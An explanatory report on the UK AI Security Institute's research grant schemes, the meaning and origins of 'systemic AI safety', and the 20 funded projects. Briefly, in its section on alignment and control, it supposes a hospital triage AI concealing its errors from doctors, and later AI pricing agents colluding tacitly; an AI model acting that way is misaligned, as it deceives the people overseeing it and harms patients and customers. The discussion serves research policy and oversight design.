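# The UK AI Security Institute's grant schemes and the research areas they named

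## What are these grant schemes, and what would it mean for them to establish a field?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It is best known for tests in which its staff try to get new AI models to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, often before the companies release them, and report what they find. Since 2024 AISI has also funded outside researchers through three grant schemes. Two of these, the Systemic AI Safety Grants of 2024 and the Alignment Project of 2025, named areas of research and invited people to work in them. It is harder to tell than the announcements suggest whether researchers adopted these names, or whether the money mostly went to work that the recipients were already doing under another label.

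### The institute

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. Donelan (2023), then technology secretary, described the taskforce's move into "a more permanent structure", the AI Safety Institute, in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee. By spring 2026 the institute had roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. AISI has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that its testing therefore depends on the companies' goodwill.

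For most of its existence, AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and documents about the grants usually name that department. Andy Burnham dissolved DSIT when he became prime minister in July 2026. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported that AI policy and dealings with AISI would go to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister. AISI's page on the government website now lists it under the Cabinet Office, but pages on AISI's own site still listed it under DSIT in October.

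The name had changed earlier, on 14 February 2025, when the technology secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. This focus excluded bias and freedom of speech. Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and ten days later a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), described these as the priorities the team had always had. That somewhat overstates the continuity, since the same announcement created a new criminal misuse team, and the institute had spent the previous autumn inviting proposals on a much wider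 set of social risks. The renaming gives a political reason, unrelated to the quality of any research, why a phrase containing the word "safety" might disappear from AISI's later documents.

AISI gives grants partly because research, as well as testing, was part of its job from the start. techUK (2024), the trade association for British technology companies, listed three founding priorities for the institute, which were evaluating advanced models, doing foundational safety research, and helping others to exchange information. The schemes also suggest a more practical reason, that AISI needed expertise it did not have. According to the notice for the first scheme, the UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), the institute had so far concentrated on AI models, while the risks also depended on the systems and infrastructure around them. A team that specialises in breaking chatbots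 has no particular knowledge of how a hospital or a telephone network fails. For alignment, the missing knowledge is more theoretical, and on its page for the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute asks for contributions from fields as different as cognitive science and information theory.

### The three schemes

| Scheme | Dates | Size of grant | Total | Awards | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
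| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Announced 22 May 2024; deadline 26 November 2024 | Up to £200,000 | Up to £8.5m announced; at most £4m in seed grants | 20 | Closed |
| Challenge Fund | Open 5 March to 1 August 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £5m | Unclear; over 100 applications in the first three months | Closed |
| Alignment Project | First round open 30 July to 10 September 2025; awards announced 20 February 2026 | £50,000 to £1m | Over £15m at launch; over £27m by February 2026 | 60 at the announcement, later "over 60" | Closed; similar programme "unlikely" in 2026 |

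UKTN's *UK offers £8.5m for AI safety research grants* (2024) reported the sum ministers announced for systemic safety grants, but the AI Safety Institute's call, which closed in November 2024, led to only 20 awards. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists the winners and gives £200,000 as the maximum award, so the 20 together cost no more than £4 million. The May 2024 notice had promised around 20 exploratory grants, followed by an invitation to bid for "more substantial proposals", and the rest of the £8.5 million was probably meant for that second stage.

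The Challenge Fund came between the two larger calls, and it matters here mainly because it carried some headings from the first to the second. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* described a £5 million programme, and Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site, lists the opening and closing dates.

The Alignment Project is on a different scale. Governments, companies and philanthropies jointly fund it. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the funding at over £15 million. The following February, DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported £27 million in funding and 60 projects in eight countries, with a second round due that summer. No second round opened that summer, and in August the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*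 stated that applications were closed and that AISI expected to run other academic grant programmes.

On these figures, the average alignment grant was about £450,000, and the alignment call had more than six times as much money as the systemic seed grants. If the alignment headings turn out to have lasted better, either the extra money or the merit of the headings could explain it.

### Alignment, control and systemic safety

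Alignment means designing AI systems that do not attempt harmful or unintended actions. AI control means preventing harm from AI systems even when they may attempt such actions. *The Alignment Project*, the AI Security Institute's entry for the fund in the government's directory of grants, lists these as two separate priority questions. Systemic AI safety focuses less on the model itself than on protecting "the societal systems and critical infrastructure into which AI is being deployed", in the words of the 2024 call as reproduced for Cambridge researchers in C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*.

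Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients to see first. An alignment researcher wants a system with no tendency to conceal its errors from the doctors, for example. Someone working on control assumes that it might conceal them, so they add a second program to check its decisions and limit which records the system can alter. A researcher in systemic safety mostly takes the system as given and asks whether the nurses can still prioritise patients themselves when it fails, and whether other hospitals with the same software hear about the failure.

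AISI's Challenge Fund listed control and alignment as separate areas, according to Business Wales, the Welsh government's advice service for companies. The Alignment Project funds both under the title "alignment", so an "alignment" grant may be for control research.

### How a call works, and what its headings do

A research call begins with a scope statement, which sets out the problem the funder wants people to work on and what it will not pay for. The funder may also list research areas within that scope, each with a name and some description of the work that would qualify. Researchers write proposals to fit the call, reviewers score them, and someone makes the final choice.

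Two parts of the state research funder UK Research and Innovation, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, led the evaluation of the systemic grants. More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), an expert panel led by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then judged the 82 on merit and potential impact, and AISI picked the 20 winners. Because AISI set the terms and made the final choice, the portfolio reflects its preferences as well as the reviewers' judgment of quality.

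AISI also influenced Challenge Fund proposals before the final assessment. Applicants who passed a first sift worked with an AISI "Research Sponsor", typically for four to six weeks, to revise their proposals, according to AISI's grants page. About three months after the launch, AISI also rewrote the fund's list of priority areas. AISI's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* says the new version followed the institute's own research agenda more closely, and encourages applicants to read it before they apply. AISI's *How to apply* describes a similar two-stage process for the Alignment Project.

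All this gives applicants good reason to write in the funder's vocabulary, but its effect on the research itself is less obvious. Suppose an engineer who has spent years on automated controllers that compete for capacity on a mobile network sees a call for systemic AI safety. She could submit the paper she was going to write anyway, with a new opening page. She could apply her methods to AI agents built from language models, which is a real change of subject. Or she could ignore the call, while an economist who has never thought about AI safety applies. Readers cannot tell from a list of project titles which of these happened.

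The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* includes the question of whether applicants rejected by the systemic scheme or the Challenge Fund could reuse the same application. Whatever the answer, the question suggests that someone thought a proposal for one scheme might also suit another.

Repackaging means funding work under a new heading when the same researchers were already doing it under another name. This can be sensible, because existing work may be good and short of money, and a funder offering a 12-month grant has good reason to choose people who already have their tools. Repackaging counts only against the claim that the call created something new.

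### Four tests

AISI made claims of that kind, but a different one for each call. In the 2024 notice, it said it wanted to "kickstart a research programme" and build a community of researchers focused on systemic AI safety. The Alignment Project's backers took the existence of their field for granted and spoke of expanding it, and the call invited people who "may have never considered this topic before". The doubt about systemic AI safety is therefore whether it is a field at all, while the doubt about alignment concerns the narrower areas that the call named and the people it drew in.

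A research heading is a recognised category when people outside the scheme use it, with a stable meaning, to organise papers, calls, teams or reviews. Four tests help show whether a heading has become one, and whether the scheme's call contributed to that.

**Do outsiders use the name with the same meaning?** Outsiders are people without a grant from the scheme. A grantee who writes "systemic AI safety" in a paper may only be acknowledging the source of the money. The meaning matters as much as the words because "systemic" is already used in finance to describe failures that spread from one bank to the next, so two authors can use the same phrase for different subjects.

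**Does the funder keep using it?** This test is the easiest to apply, since it requires checking only AISI's later calls, research agenda and team names. It is also the weakest, because a funder can keep using a phrase that nobody else wants or drop one that others have taken up. After February 2025, AISI also had a political reason, already mentioned, to prefer other words.

**Did the call bring in new people or questions?** To test this, we can compare what the grantees published before the award with what they proposed to do with it. This test bears most directly on whether grantees repackaged existing work. A call can pass even if its name falls out of use. For example, a specialist in workplace training might spend the next decade studying AI risks without using the name under which the work was first funded.

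**Are other calls, reviews, teams or venues organised around the heading?** This is the hardest test to meet, because somebody else has to stake money or reputation on the heading, as when a second funder opens a call, a university advertises a post or conference organisers set up a track. These things take time, so failing the test means less for a heading whose first grants date from February 2026 than for one from 2024.

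The tests can give different results. A heading that does well on outside use and on organising other people's work is a recognised category, though it may have been one before AISI existed, in which case AISI adopted it. If the name continues to appear only in AISI's own documents and the grantees continue their work as before, the heading is better described as a repackaging of existing work.

### Why cause is hard to show

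Even good results on all four would not show what the call itself had caused. Interest in AI safety was growing anyway, and some grantees would have moved towards it without AISI. To estimate the call's effect, one would want to know what similar researchers did without the money.

The systemic scheme turned down 62 of its 82 shortlisted applications. These are an obvious comparison group, since reviewers thought well enough of them to send them to the panel. If the unsuccessful applicants went on to do similar research with other funding, the grants changed little. If most of them returned to their earlier subjects while the winners stayed in the field, that would be fair evidence of an effect. The best comparison would be between proposals just above and just below the funding cutoff, since the strongest winners might have done well without a grant. But AISI's announcement names only the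 20 winners.

Funders try to deal with the problem in advance. The AI Security Institute asked Challenge Fund applicants for research that "would not otherwise occur", and the UK government said that such work would have priority. This is the right thing to ask about, but applicants had the strongest interest in saying that their research depended on the grant, and they had to answer before anyone could know whether it did.

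The 62 unsuccessful applicants would be an imperfect control group, because they too had read the call and spent weeks describing their work as systemic AI safety. If some of them kept the idea after losing, the call influenced them without funding them, and comparing winners with losers would understate its effect. One would also need researchers in the same disciplines who never applied. Without either group, the before-and-after record of the grantees can show that a grantee changed direction, and sometimes that the change came soon after the award. It can also rule out some claims of novelty, where grantees had published the same work years earlier. It cannot show how many of the others would have changed direction anyway.

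## What did the 2024 call mean by "systemic AI safety", and where did the term come from?

AISI's one-sentence definition of systemic AI safety is about protecting societal systems and critical infrastructure from AI-related risks. This is too broad to guide an applicant, since almost any government policy aims to protect society from something. AISI gave more detail in a companion document, which used one worked example to show the limits of the term and listed five general problems and ten sectors where it wanted research.

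### The misinformation example

The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* gives fine-tuning a language model to make it more accurate as the model-focused answer to AI-generated misinformation. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. AISI would not fund this work, but it would fund research on how to build users' trust in legitimate digital content, even if AI output often remains unreliable. For example, a newspaper might attach a digital signature to its photographs so that readers can check where they came from.

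The signature works no matter which model produced the fakes. That is useful to a government with no power to make companies change their models, especially when anyone can download a model and retrain it. The disadvantage is that newspapers and readers have to do the work instead of the company whose model produces the falsehoods.

The definition, in the version that C2D3 reposted, also includes enabling AI's benefits as one purpose of protecting society. Ministers emphasised this when applications opened in October 2024, and the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* presented the scheme as a way to raise public trust while AI spread through the economy. A hospital that refuses to use a good diagnostic system therefore has a systemic AI safety problem, as does a hospital that trusts a bad one.

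### Two to five years

AISI asked applicants to consider how AI might develop over the next two to five years, or until late 2029 at the latest. It expected more sectors to adopt AI, synthetic audio and video to improve, and models to adapt to their users' tastes and beliefs. It also expected models to act on users' behalf and interact with one another more often. AISI was "less interested" in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer to develop.

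This mostly sets aside the scenario behind much alignment research, in which AI systems far more capable than people pursue aims that nobody gave them, and also an economy in which AI does nearly all the work. But AISI did not keep strictly to this limit. It also asked how situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-modification would affect how AI agents interact. Both capabilities also concern researchers who worry about losing control of AI.

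### The five general problems

AISI called these "cross-cutting", meaning that they arise in many sectors at once.

**Monitoring systemic risks.** The people who notice that AI is causing problems are often not the ones who can fix them. AISI asked how incident reports could pass between these groups, and what AI researchers could learn from the stress tests and simulations used in finance, epidemiology and climate science. It also asked how the structure of the AI market affects the risk. For example, if most hospitals buy AI from the same supplier, a fault in its product would affect all of them.

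**Markets for AI risk.** An insurer that charges a company more for using a poorly supervised AI system gives the company a reason to supervise it better. To set the price, the insurer has to estimate how often things go wrong and how much they cost. AISI wanted better ways to price both continuing harms to particular communities and rare catastrophes. Catastrophes are much harder to price because there are few or no past cases from which to calculate a premium.

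**Infrastructure for AI agents.** An AI agent is a model that carries out complex tasks, such as booking a trip or managing an account, on digital platforms with little supervision. AISI suggested that agents could carry identifiers and be monitored as they work, and that platforms could log their actions. It thought risks could arise between an agent and its user, between an agent and the wider world, between two agents, or from the unplanned combined behaviour of a large population of agents. A developer who tests one agent before release will probably miss most risks of the last two kinds.

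**Governance tools** include both institutions and technology. One question was whether software could let regulators watch for risks in real time without exposing private data. Another concerned circuit breakers, a term AISI probably took from stock exchanges, which automatically halt trading when prices fall too fast. An AI equivalent might pause a group of agents until a person has looked at what they are doing.

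**Over-reliance and under-reliance.** Many people or companies may act on an AI system's wrong answers, or be unprepared when the system suddenly stops working. The second problem can happen even if the system has never made a mistake, and a very reliable system may make it more likely because staff stop practising the work themselves.

AISI developed this last problem into a sample problem statement about chatbots that give legal and medical advice. AISI thought that public bodies did not know how many people used these chatbots, had no standard measure of how much reliance was appropriate, and had no scenarios for how heavy use would affect the two professions. Existing tests such as MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, measure whether a model answers correctly, not how often patients follow its advice when they should have seen a doctor. The statement illustrates what AISI meant by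 a systems focus, because all three gaps concern the people around the chatbot.

### The ten sectors

The sectors were democracy and media; education; the economy and the labour market; health and biosecurity; finance and insurance; law; emergency services; transport; food, water and energy; and communications and information technology.

In finance, AISI worried that AI tools might collude, price unfairly or trade on inside information without anyone intending it, and that many tools might fail together. It suggested simulating such failures and monitoring markets in real time. For emergency services, it mentioned AI assistants for police call handlers and systems that watch for wildfires. These systems could send help to the wrong place, reinforce social biases, or fail at the same moment in a crisis. Attackers might also use AI against emergency services to make another attack worse.

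On the labour market, AISI asked how AI could help retrain workers and what would encourage firms to use AI alongside people instead of replacing them. These are questions for labour economists and have little to do with accidents or attacks. One suggestion under health was AI tools for companies that make DNA to order. The tools would check whether a customer's sequence could belong to a dangerous pathogen.

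AISI did not treat the list as complete and invited applicants to propose other problems. In its launch post, *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, it asked people to "help us shape our understanding" of the subject by applying. This was candid, and reasonable for a first round of small grants. But it left the term without a settled meaning when AISI gave out the money, and a specialist in almost any public service could find a way to use it.

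### The two traditions AISI cited

AISI said that systemic AI safety drew on sociotechnical research, which studies technology together with the people and institutions that use it. It cited *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The paper proposes three layers of evaluation. The first, capability, covers what the AI system and its components do in isolation. The second covers what happens when people use the system, and the third covers its effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

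Weidinger and colleagues also use misinformation to explain their framework. Capability tests can show whether a model is likely to produce false statements. Whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who reads them and on factors such as whether the application clearly labels synthetic content. Whether public trust in the media then declines depends on social norms and on institutions such as fact-checkers. AISI's version of the example excludes the first layer, model capability, and keeps roughly the other two.

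There was a fair case for concentrating on human interaction and systemic impact. The paper reviewed all the safety evaluations of generative AI it could identify up to 10 October 2023, and found that most tested capability while few examined either of these. It did not claim to be complete, and a shortage of evaluations does not prove a shortage of remedies, but the finding suggests that researchers had neglected the area AISI chose.

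AISI's second reference was to safety science in engineering, in particular Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Dobbe applies to AI the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in aviation and other industries that depend on software. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) quotes Leveson's definition of system safety as the management of hazards through analysis, design and management procedures. She uses "hazard" to mean a state of the system that will lead to an accident if the conditions around it are bad enough.

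In Dobbe's account, Leveson's first lesson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. For example, changing a program that predicts where crimes will occur cannot by itself break the feedback loop between policing and the program's data. Even if developers remove the program's measurable bias, police who already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily will keep making more arrests there, and those arrests become training data for the next version.

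The two traditions are closer than AISI's separate references suggest, because Weidinger and colleagues also rely on Leveson's argument that engineers cannot establish the safety of a complex system by checking its parts one at a time.

AISI's boundary, however, does not match either source very well. Leveson's approach requires engineers to look beyond the component, but they must still fix the component where it is dangerous. Dobbe gives the example of a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016. The car's Autopilot did not brake for a lorry crossing the road, and American accident investigators found that it could not recognise such a lorry and that its design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe therefore wants better conditions to keep drivers engaged, and a vision system that can detect a crossing lorry or that operates only where its errors are harmless. Under AISI's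 call, work on the driver's attention would probably have qualified, but retraining the vision system would not.

System safety also assumes that somebody is in control. In Leveson's process model, a controller needs a safety goal, the ability to act on the system, feedback about its state, and an accurate idea of how it works. An airline or a power station has people in that position, but it is hard to say who they would be for "democracy and media". Dobbe partly answers this by including regulators and other institutions in what he calls the safety control structure. Some of AISI's questions, such as who owns the risk when a hospital adopts AI, are also about identifying a controller where none is obvious. Still, the method has its best record in industries that already have a controller, and AISI was asking researchers to apply it well beyond them.

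### The earlier "systemic safety"

AI researchers were most likely to have met the phrase before in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which AISI's document does not mention. The paper sets out four problems for people who work on machine learning (ML), the branch of computing in which programs learn from data. They are robustness, monitoring, alignment and, at least in the version that most readers now see, "systemic safety".

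The term "systemic safety" replaced an earlier one, "external safety". *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* appeared on 28 September 2021 and went through five versions, the last dated 16 June 2022. In his comments on the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Hendrycks calls one section "External Safety" and describes it as technical research to reduce governance risks. By the final version, the heading was "Systemic Safety". The idea therefore dates to 2021, but the term came later. "External" was arguably the better word, since the section is about dangers that come from outside the AI system.

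Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an AI system is more likely to fail, or to serve the wrong purpose, if its surroundings are insecure or turbulent. For example, a well-made model is of little use if a thief can break into the computer that runs it. They also point to the Cold War, when nuclear weapons worked reliably but were still extremely dangerous because leaders misunderstood one another. They propose using machine learning to make these surroundings safer, for example by improving cyber defence and government decisions.

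| | Hendrycks and colleagues, final version | AISI's 2024 call |
|---|---|---|
| What might fail | AI systems, because of their surroundings | Societal systems, because of AI |
| Main remedy | New uses of machine learning | Any method, including insurance, standards and staff training |
| Cyber defence | Detect intruders; find and repair flaws in code | Automated threat detection and response |
| Foresight | Forecasts to help leaders in a crisis | Scenarios and stress tests of AI's effects on a sector |
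| Tools for regulators | A possible addition | One of the five general problems |
| Jobs and education | Not included | Two of the ten sectors |
| Intended researchers | Mainly specialists in machine learning | Any field |

The most important difference is in the first row. Hendrycks and colleagues were concerned mainly with how the world around an AI system could make it fail, while AISI was concerned with how AI could harm the world. This is why only AISI's list includes jobs and education. A language model may well disrupt a school's exams, but a badly run school does not make the model malfunction.

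The two overlap almost completely on cyber defence. A project that trains a program to find weaknesses in software before criminals do could fit under either heading. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted such work for two reasons: attackers might take control of AI systems through ordinary software, and AI might make attacks on power grids and other infrastructure easier. AISI gave only the second reason. Its paragraph on cyber defence is the only one of the ten to use the exact phrase "systemic safety". This may suggest that AISI borrowed the term, but the phrase is ordinary enough that two groups could easily have chosen it separately.

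Before AISI's announcement in May 2024, other writers had interpreted the phrase in different ways. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), published that February, lists systemic safety with monitoring, robustness and alignment, but treats it as a matter of trustworthy software and secure computing environments. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), published in April, credits the 2022 version of the four problems and describes systemic safety as the safety of the larger context in which people deploy a system. This is close to AISI's meaning. AISI may have taken the term from this literature or come up with it independently.

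### "Systemic risk" in finance and in EU law

Two older or better-known uses of "systemic" add to the confusion. One is in finance, where the word refers to failures that spread from one bank to others, even those that had no dealings with the first.

Some of AISI's examples fit this meaning well, including simultaneous failures across transport networks and the many financial tools that might fail together. Others do not fit, such as AI making homework a poor test of what pupils know, because each school would have that problem separately and would not pass it to other schools. AISI used "systemic" both for harm that spreads through a system and for harm to anything that could be called a system.

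The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models, with effects on health, safety, rights or society that could spread widely. The law presumes that a model is this capable if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations to train it. The developer must then test the model and reduce the risks. It might well do this by fine-tuning the model, which AISI's call excluded. Work on systemic risk under the Act could therefore have almost nothing in common with the research AISI funded.

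### Hard cases for the boundary

The line between models and systems is clear in the misinformation example but less clear for agents, which AISI specifically asked about. An agent identifier, something like a number plate, lets a website see which agent it is dealing with and who is responsible for it. If the website refuses to serve agents without one, that counts as systems work, because the agents themselves don't have to change. A developer could instead serve the same purpose through fine-tuning, by training its agent to identify itself truthfully whenever someone asks.

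Collusion is harder to classify. Suppose two shops use AI agents to set their prices, and each agent learns that when it cuts a price, the other does too. Both may keep prices high without ever exchanging a message. Testing either agent alone would reveal nothing wrong, so the problem belongs to the system. AISI would presumably have funded a simulated market to study this, or a tool to help regulators spot it. But anyone who builds the simulation will want to know whether retraining the agents stops the collusion, because that is the obvious remedy to compare with a new market rule. The same experiment would then include work on the agents themselves as well as on the system.

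AISI's own list contains similar difficulties. AISI invited better methods "to assure AI tools in finance", but checking whether a trading tool is fit for use largely means testing the model inside it. It also invited new AI tools for cyber defence, which would have to be trained. The most workable reading is that a project was in scope if it could succeed without changing the AI system that caused the risk. Under that reading, a threat detector is in scope because it is a new model that leaves the attacker's unchanged, while training an agent not to collude is out of scope because it changes the agent itself.

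This rule makes sense for spending a limited budget, because other people, including AISI's own staff, already worked on models. It works much less well as the boundary of a research field, because researchers need to compare the available remedies and sometimes conclude that the cheapest one is to fix the model. Weidinger and colleagues warn that the boundaries between their layers are gradual, and that developers can often control the effects of interactions between layers. Researchers who followed AISI's rule strictly would have to leave such cases to someone else.

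### What was new

Official descriptions differed on whether the field already existed. When ministers announced the scheme in May 2024, the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* called systemic AI safety an "emerging field". The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants*, in the government's directory of grants, includes among its goals to "found a new field of research", which implies that the field did not yet exist. It also mentions funding groups that AISI knew little about or had underestimated, a more modest and plausible aim for 20 small grants.

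Most of the questions were not new, as AISI's own references show. It cited a paper on agent identifiers from earlier the same year, and its passage on the labour market referred to 2011 work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. Insurers, too, have long had to price rare disasters. As we have seen, a similar phrase to "systemic AI safety" had also been in use for at least two years.

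It is easier to argue that the combination was new. Hendrycks and colleagues had left out labour economists and teachers, while Weidinger and colleagues had written mainly about how to evaluate AI systems. AISI combined their subjects with insurance, DNA screening and the regulation of agents, and asked for practical remedies as well as measurements. Whether this made a field depends on whether the researchers could learn from one another. Specialists in emergency calls and power grids might both learn from research on how operators lose skills when a machine does their job, but it is less clear what either would learn from a study of wages.

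The funding was new for AISI, which had concentrated on models until then. It was also the part of the scheme most likely to change what researchers did, because someone who already studied failures in transport networks might well have needed £200,000 but didn't need a new term for the work.

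## Which 20 systemic safety projects were funded, and what did they find?

In May 2024 the government called these awards "fast grants", but applications did not open until 15 October. Rishi Sunak called a general election on the day ministers announced the scheme in Seoul, and the new Labour government gave the details, as Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported. The change of government probably explains much of the delay.

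In May the UK government had put Shahar Avin and Christopher Summerfield in charge of the scheme. Avin came on secondment from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Summerfield was a research director at AISI. The announcement also named the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, as a partner in running the scheme. By October the Turing was no longer listed as a partner, and it later won one of the 20 grants.

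### Applications and selection

The UK government put £4 million into the first phase and kept the other £4.5 million for later ones.

Applicants had six weeks between the opening and the deadline. This favoured researchers who already had an idea and only needed to write it up, because six weeks is little time to learn a new subject and find partners in another discipline. AISI did make applying a little easier, though, by asking for only a rough budget at first.

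The reviewers had even less time, because AISI had promised applicants in its FAQ that they would hear by mid-December, about three weeks after the deadline, whether they had reached the expert panel. There were more than 300 applications and just over 150 reviewers, so each reviewer would have had about two proposals if each proposal was read once, and more if AISI wanted several opinions on each.

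At most 27% of the applications reached the panel, and 24% of those won a grant, so fewer than one in 15 applicants succeeded. That is a low success rate for a seed grant, and it suggests that AISI could have filled the scheme several times over.

AISI also warned in its FAQ that it might use "partial randomisation" to draw up the shortlist. Funders sometimes do this because reviewers can usually identify the best and worst proposals but disagree about those in the middle, so drawing lots is fairer than ranking them. A lottery would also have created a fairer comparison group, because chance would have decided which of several similar proposals reached the panel. The comparison would still be weak, since three-quarters of those who reached the panel got no money either. AISI did not mention a lottery when it announced the winners.

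A British organisation had to lead each project, but it could pass up to 30% of the grant to partners abroad. The winners include teams with members at McGill University and the Mila institute in Canada, and at Queensland University of Technology in Australia.

AISI planned to name the winners by the end of January 2025 and make the first grants in February. The announcement is undated, but it uses the name that the institute adopted on 14 February, so it came at least two weeks late. It most likely came soon after that date, and no later than 12 June, because AISI's *Grants* web page described the 20 projects as already under way while still inviting people to an event on that day. Since the grants lasted 12 months, most of the projects should have finished by the summer of 2026.

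### The second phase

AISI intended the seed grants as a trial. The FAQ gave two main measures of success for the first phase: whether it identified promising directions for larger grants, and whether the grantees and others came to a shared understanding of systemic AI safety. AISI expected to use the results to decide what to fund in the second phase.

There appears to be no public record of a second phase. By the spring of 2025, AISI was describing the scheme's objectives in the past tense and advertising the Challenge Fund instead. That fund's £5 million was close to the £4.5 million left over from the systemic scheme, so AISI may have moved the money, but this is undocumented. Either way, the Challenge Fund did not replace what AISI had promised, because it had the same £200,000 limit per project and opened too early to draw on the results of the systemic projects, which had barely begun.

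The AI Security Institute still expects to run other academic grant programmes, so it could launch a larger call for systemic safety projects. Until it does, a team whose seed project went well has to look for money elsewhere, and a 12-month grant gives little time to build a community of researchers.

### The 20 projects

The table sorts the projects by subject and applies the rule suggested earlier that a project is systems-focused if it could succeed without changing the AI system that causes the risk. The AI Security Institute's published titles and one-line descriptions are weak evidence for some of these judgements. Some titles are shortened.

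| Subject | Project | Leads | Systems-focused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents | Babuta, Janjeva and Stockwell (Alan Turing Institute) | Yes |
| Disinformation | Trustworthy AI agents for information veracity | Bronstein, Rabbany and Huang (Oxford, McGill, Mila) | Borderline: the remedy is a new AI tool that must itself be reliable |
| Work | Work for AI Safety (WAIS) | Neff (Queen Mary) | Yes |
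| Work | Evolving human-AI competencies | Bentley, Meadow and Wavell (King's College London, Seabot Maritime, Frontier Robotics) | Yes |
| Public sector | Guiding the boots on the ground | Sheil, Schooling and Ganesh (Cambridge, Anglia Ruskin) | Yes |
| Health | CLIO: clinical LLM integration and oversight | Shuaib (Newton's Tree) | Yes |
| Law | Agentic AI in judicial decision-making | Keers, Liu and McCarroll (Ulster) | Yes, judging by the title |
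| Finance | AEGIS: a guide for investment strategies | Serb and Prodromakis (Edinburgh) | Unclear |
| High-hazard industry | SAFEHAZ | Thomson and Waine (Health and Safety Executive, Emlyn Square) | Yes |
| Transport | Systemic risk of synthetic data in autonomous vehicle development | Lu, Palade and Davis (Coventry) | Borderline: the data may train the car's own model |
| Incidents | A learning infrastructure for systemic AI safety | Macrae (Nottingham) | Yes |
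| Accountability | BRA(AI)N | Liza, Ahmed and Deane (East Anglia, Sussex) | Unclear |
| Privacy | WearAI: AI in smart wearables | McGill, Jones and Guha (Glasgow, Edinburgh) | Yes |
| Privacy | PRIV-LOC: finding where a photograph was taken | Ehsan, Stilgoe and Milford (Southampton, UCL, Queensland) | Borderline: one could protect the photograph or retrain the model |
| Security | C3Infer: confidential inference | Kogias and Haddadi (Imperial) | Borderline |
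| Agents | The safety of operating-system agents | Bibi, Torr and Mahdi (Oxford) | Borderline |
| Agents | Cooperation among AI agents in telecoms | Zaidi, Nizami and Hafeez (Leeds) | Yes |
| Agents | Cooperative behaviour of generative agents | Du (King's College London) | Yes, for the most part |
| Agents | Behaviour of AI agents in games | Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (Edinburgh) | Borderline: it aims to improve the agents |
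| Decision-making | AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model | Hawes and Chang (Oxford) | No |

Eleven of the projects fit the call's definition fairly well and only one clearly falls outside it, but their coverage of the call's topics is patchy. No title mentions the emergency services, or insurance and the pricing of AI risk, which was one of the call's five general problems. Six titles contain the word "agents" or "agentic".

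One grant went to the Health and Safety Executive, the government's workplace safety regulator. System safety requires a controller, and many of AISI's ten sectors have no obvious one. The Health and Safety Executive comes close because it already inspects dangerous workplaces, and it could use what it learned in its own inspections.

Only four of the 20 titles use "systemic" or "systemically", although the fund has "systemic" in its name. Two of the four, Neff's and the one from Coventry, refer to "systemic risk", and the Coventry project may well use the phrase in its financial sense. Synthetic data is artificial material, such as computer-generated street scenes, that developers use in place of real recordings. If several carmakers relied on scenes from the same generator, and those scenes never included a cyclist in fog, all their cars might fail to detect one.

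Bentley's title refers to "systemically safe" machines, but only Carl Macrae's contains the full phrase "systemic AI safety". Macrae's project was to develop ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them, which is almost exactly the monitoring work requested in the call. Air accident investigators would tell every other airline about a faulty part, but a hospital that finds its triage software ranking patients badly has no equivalent body to warn other hospitals.

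### Three hard cases

The parity project is the furthest from the call's definition. The philosopher Ruth Chang has long argued that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good either. Suppose someone cannot choose between a career in law and one in music. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law should decide it, but for many people it wouldn't. A program that gives every option a single score cannot represent such a choice, because any small increase breaks a tie between equal scores.

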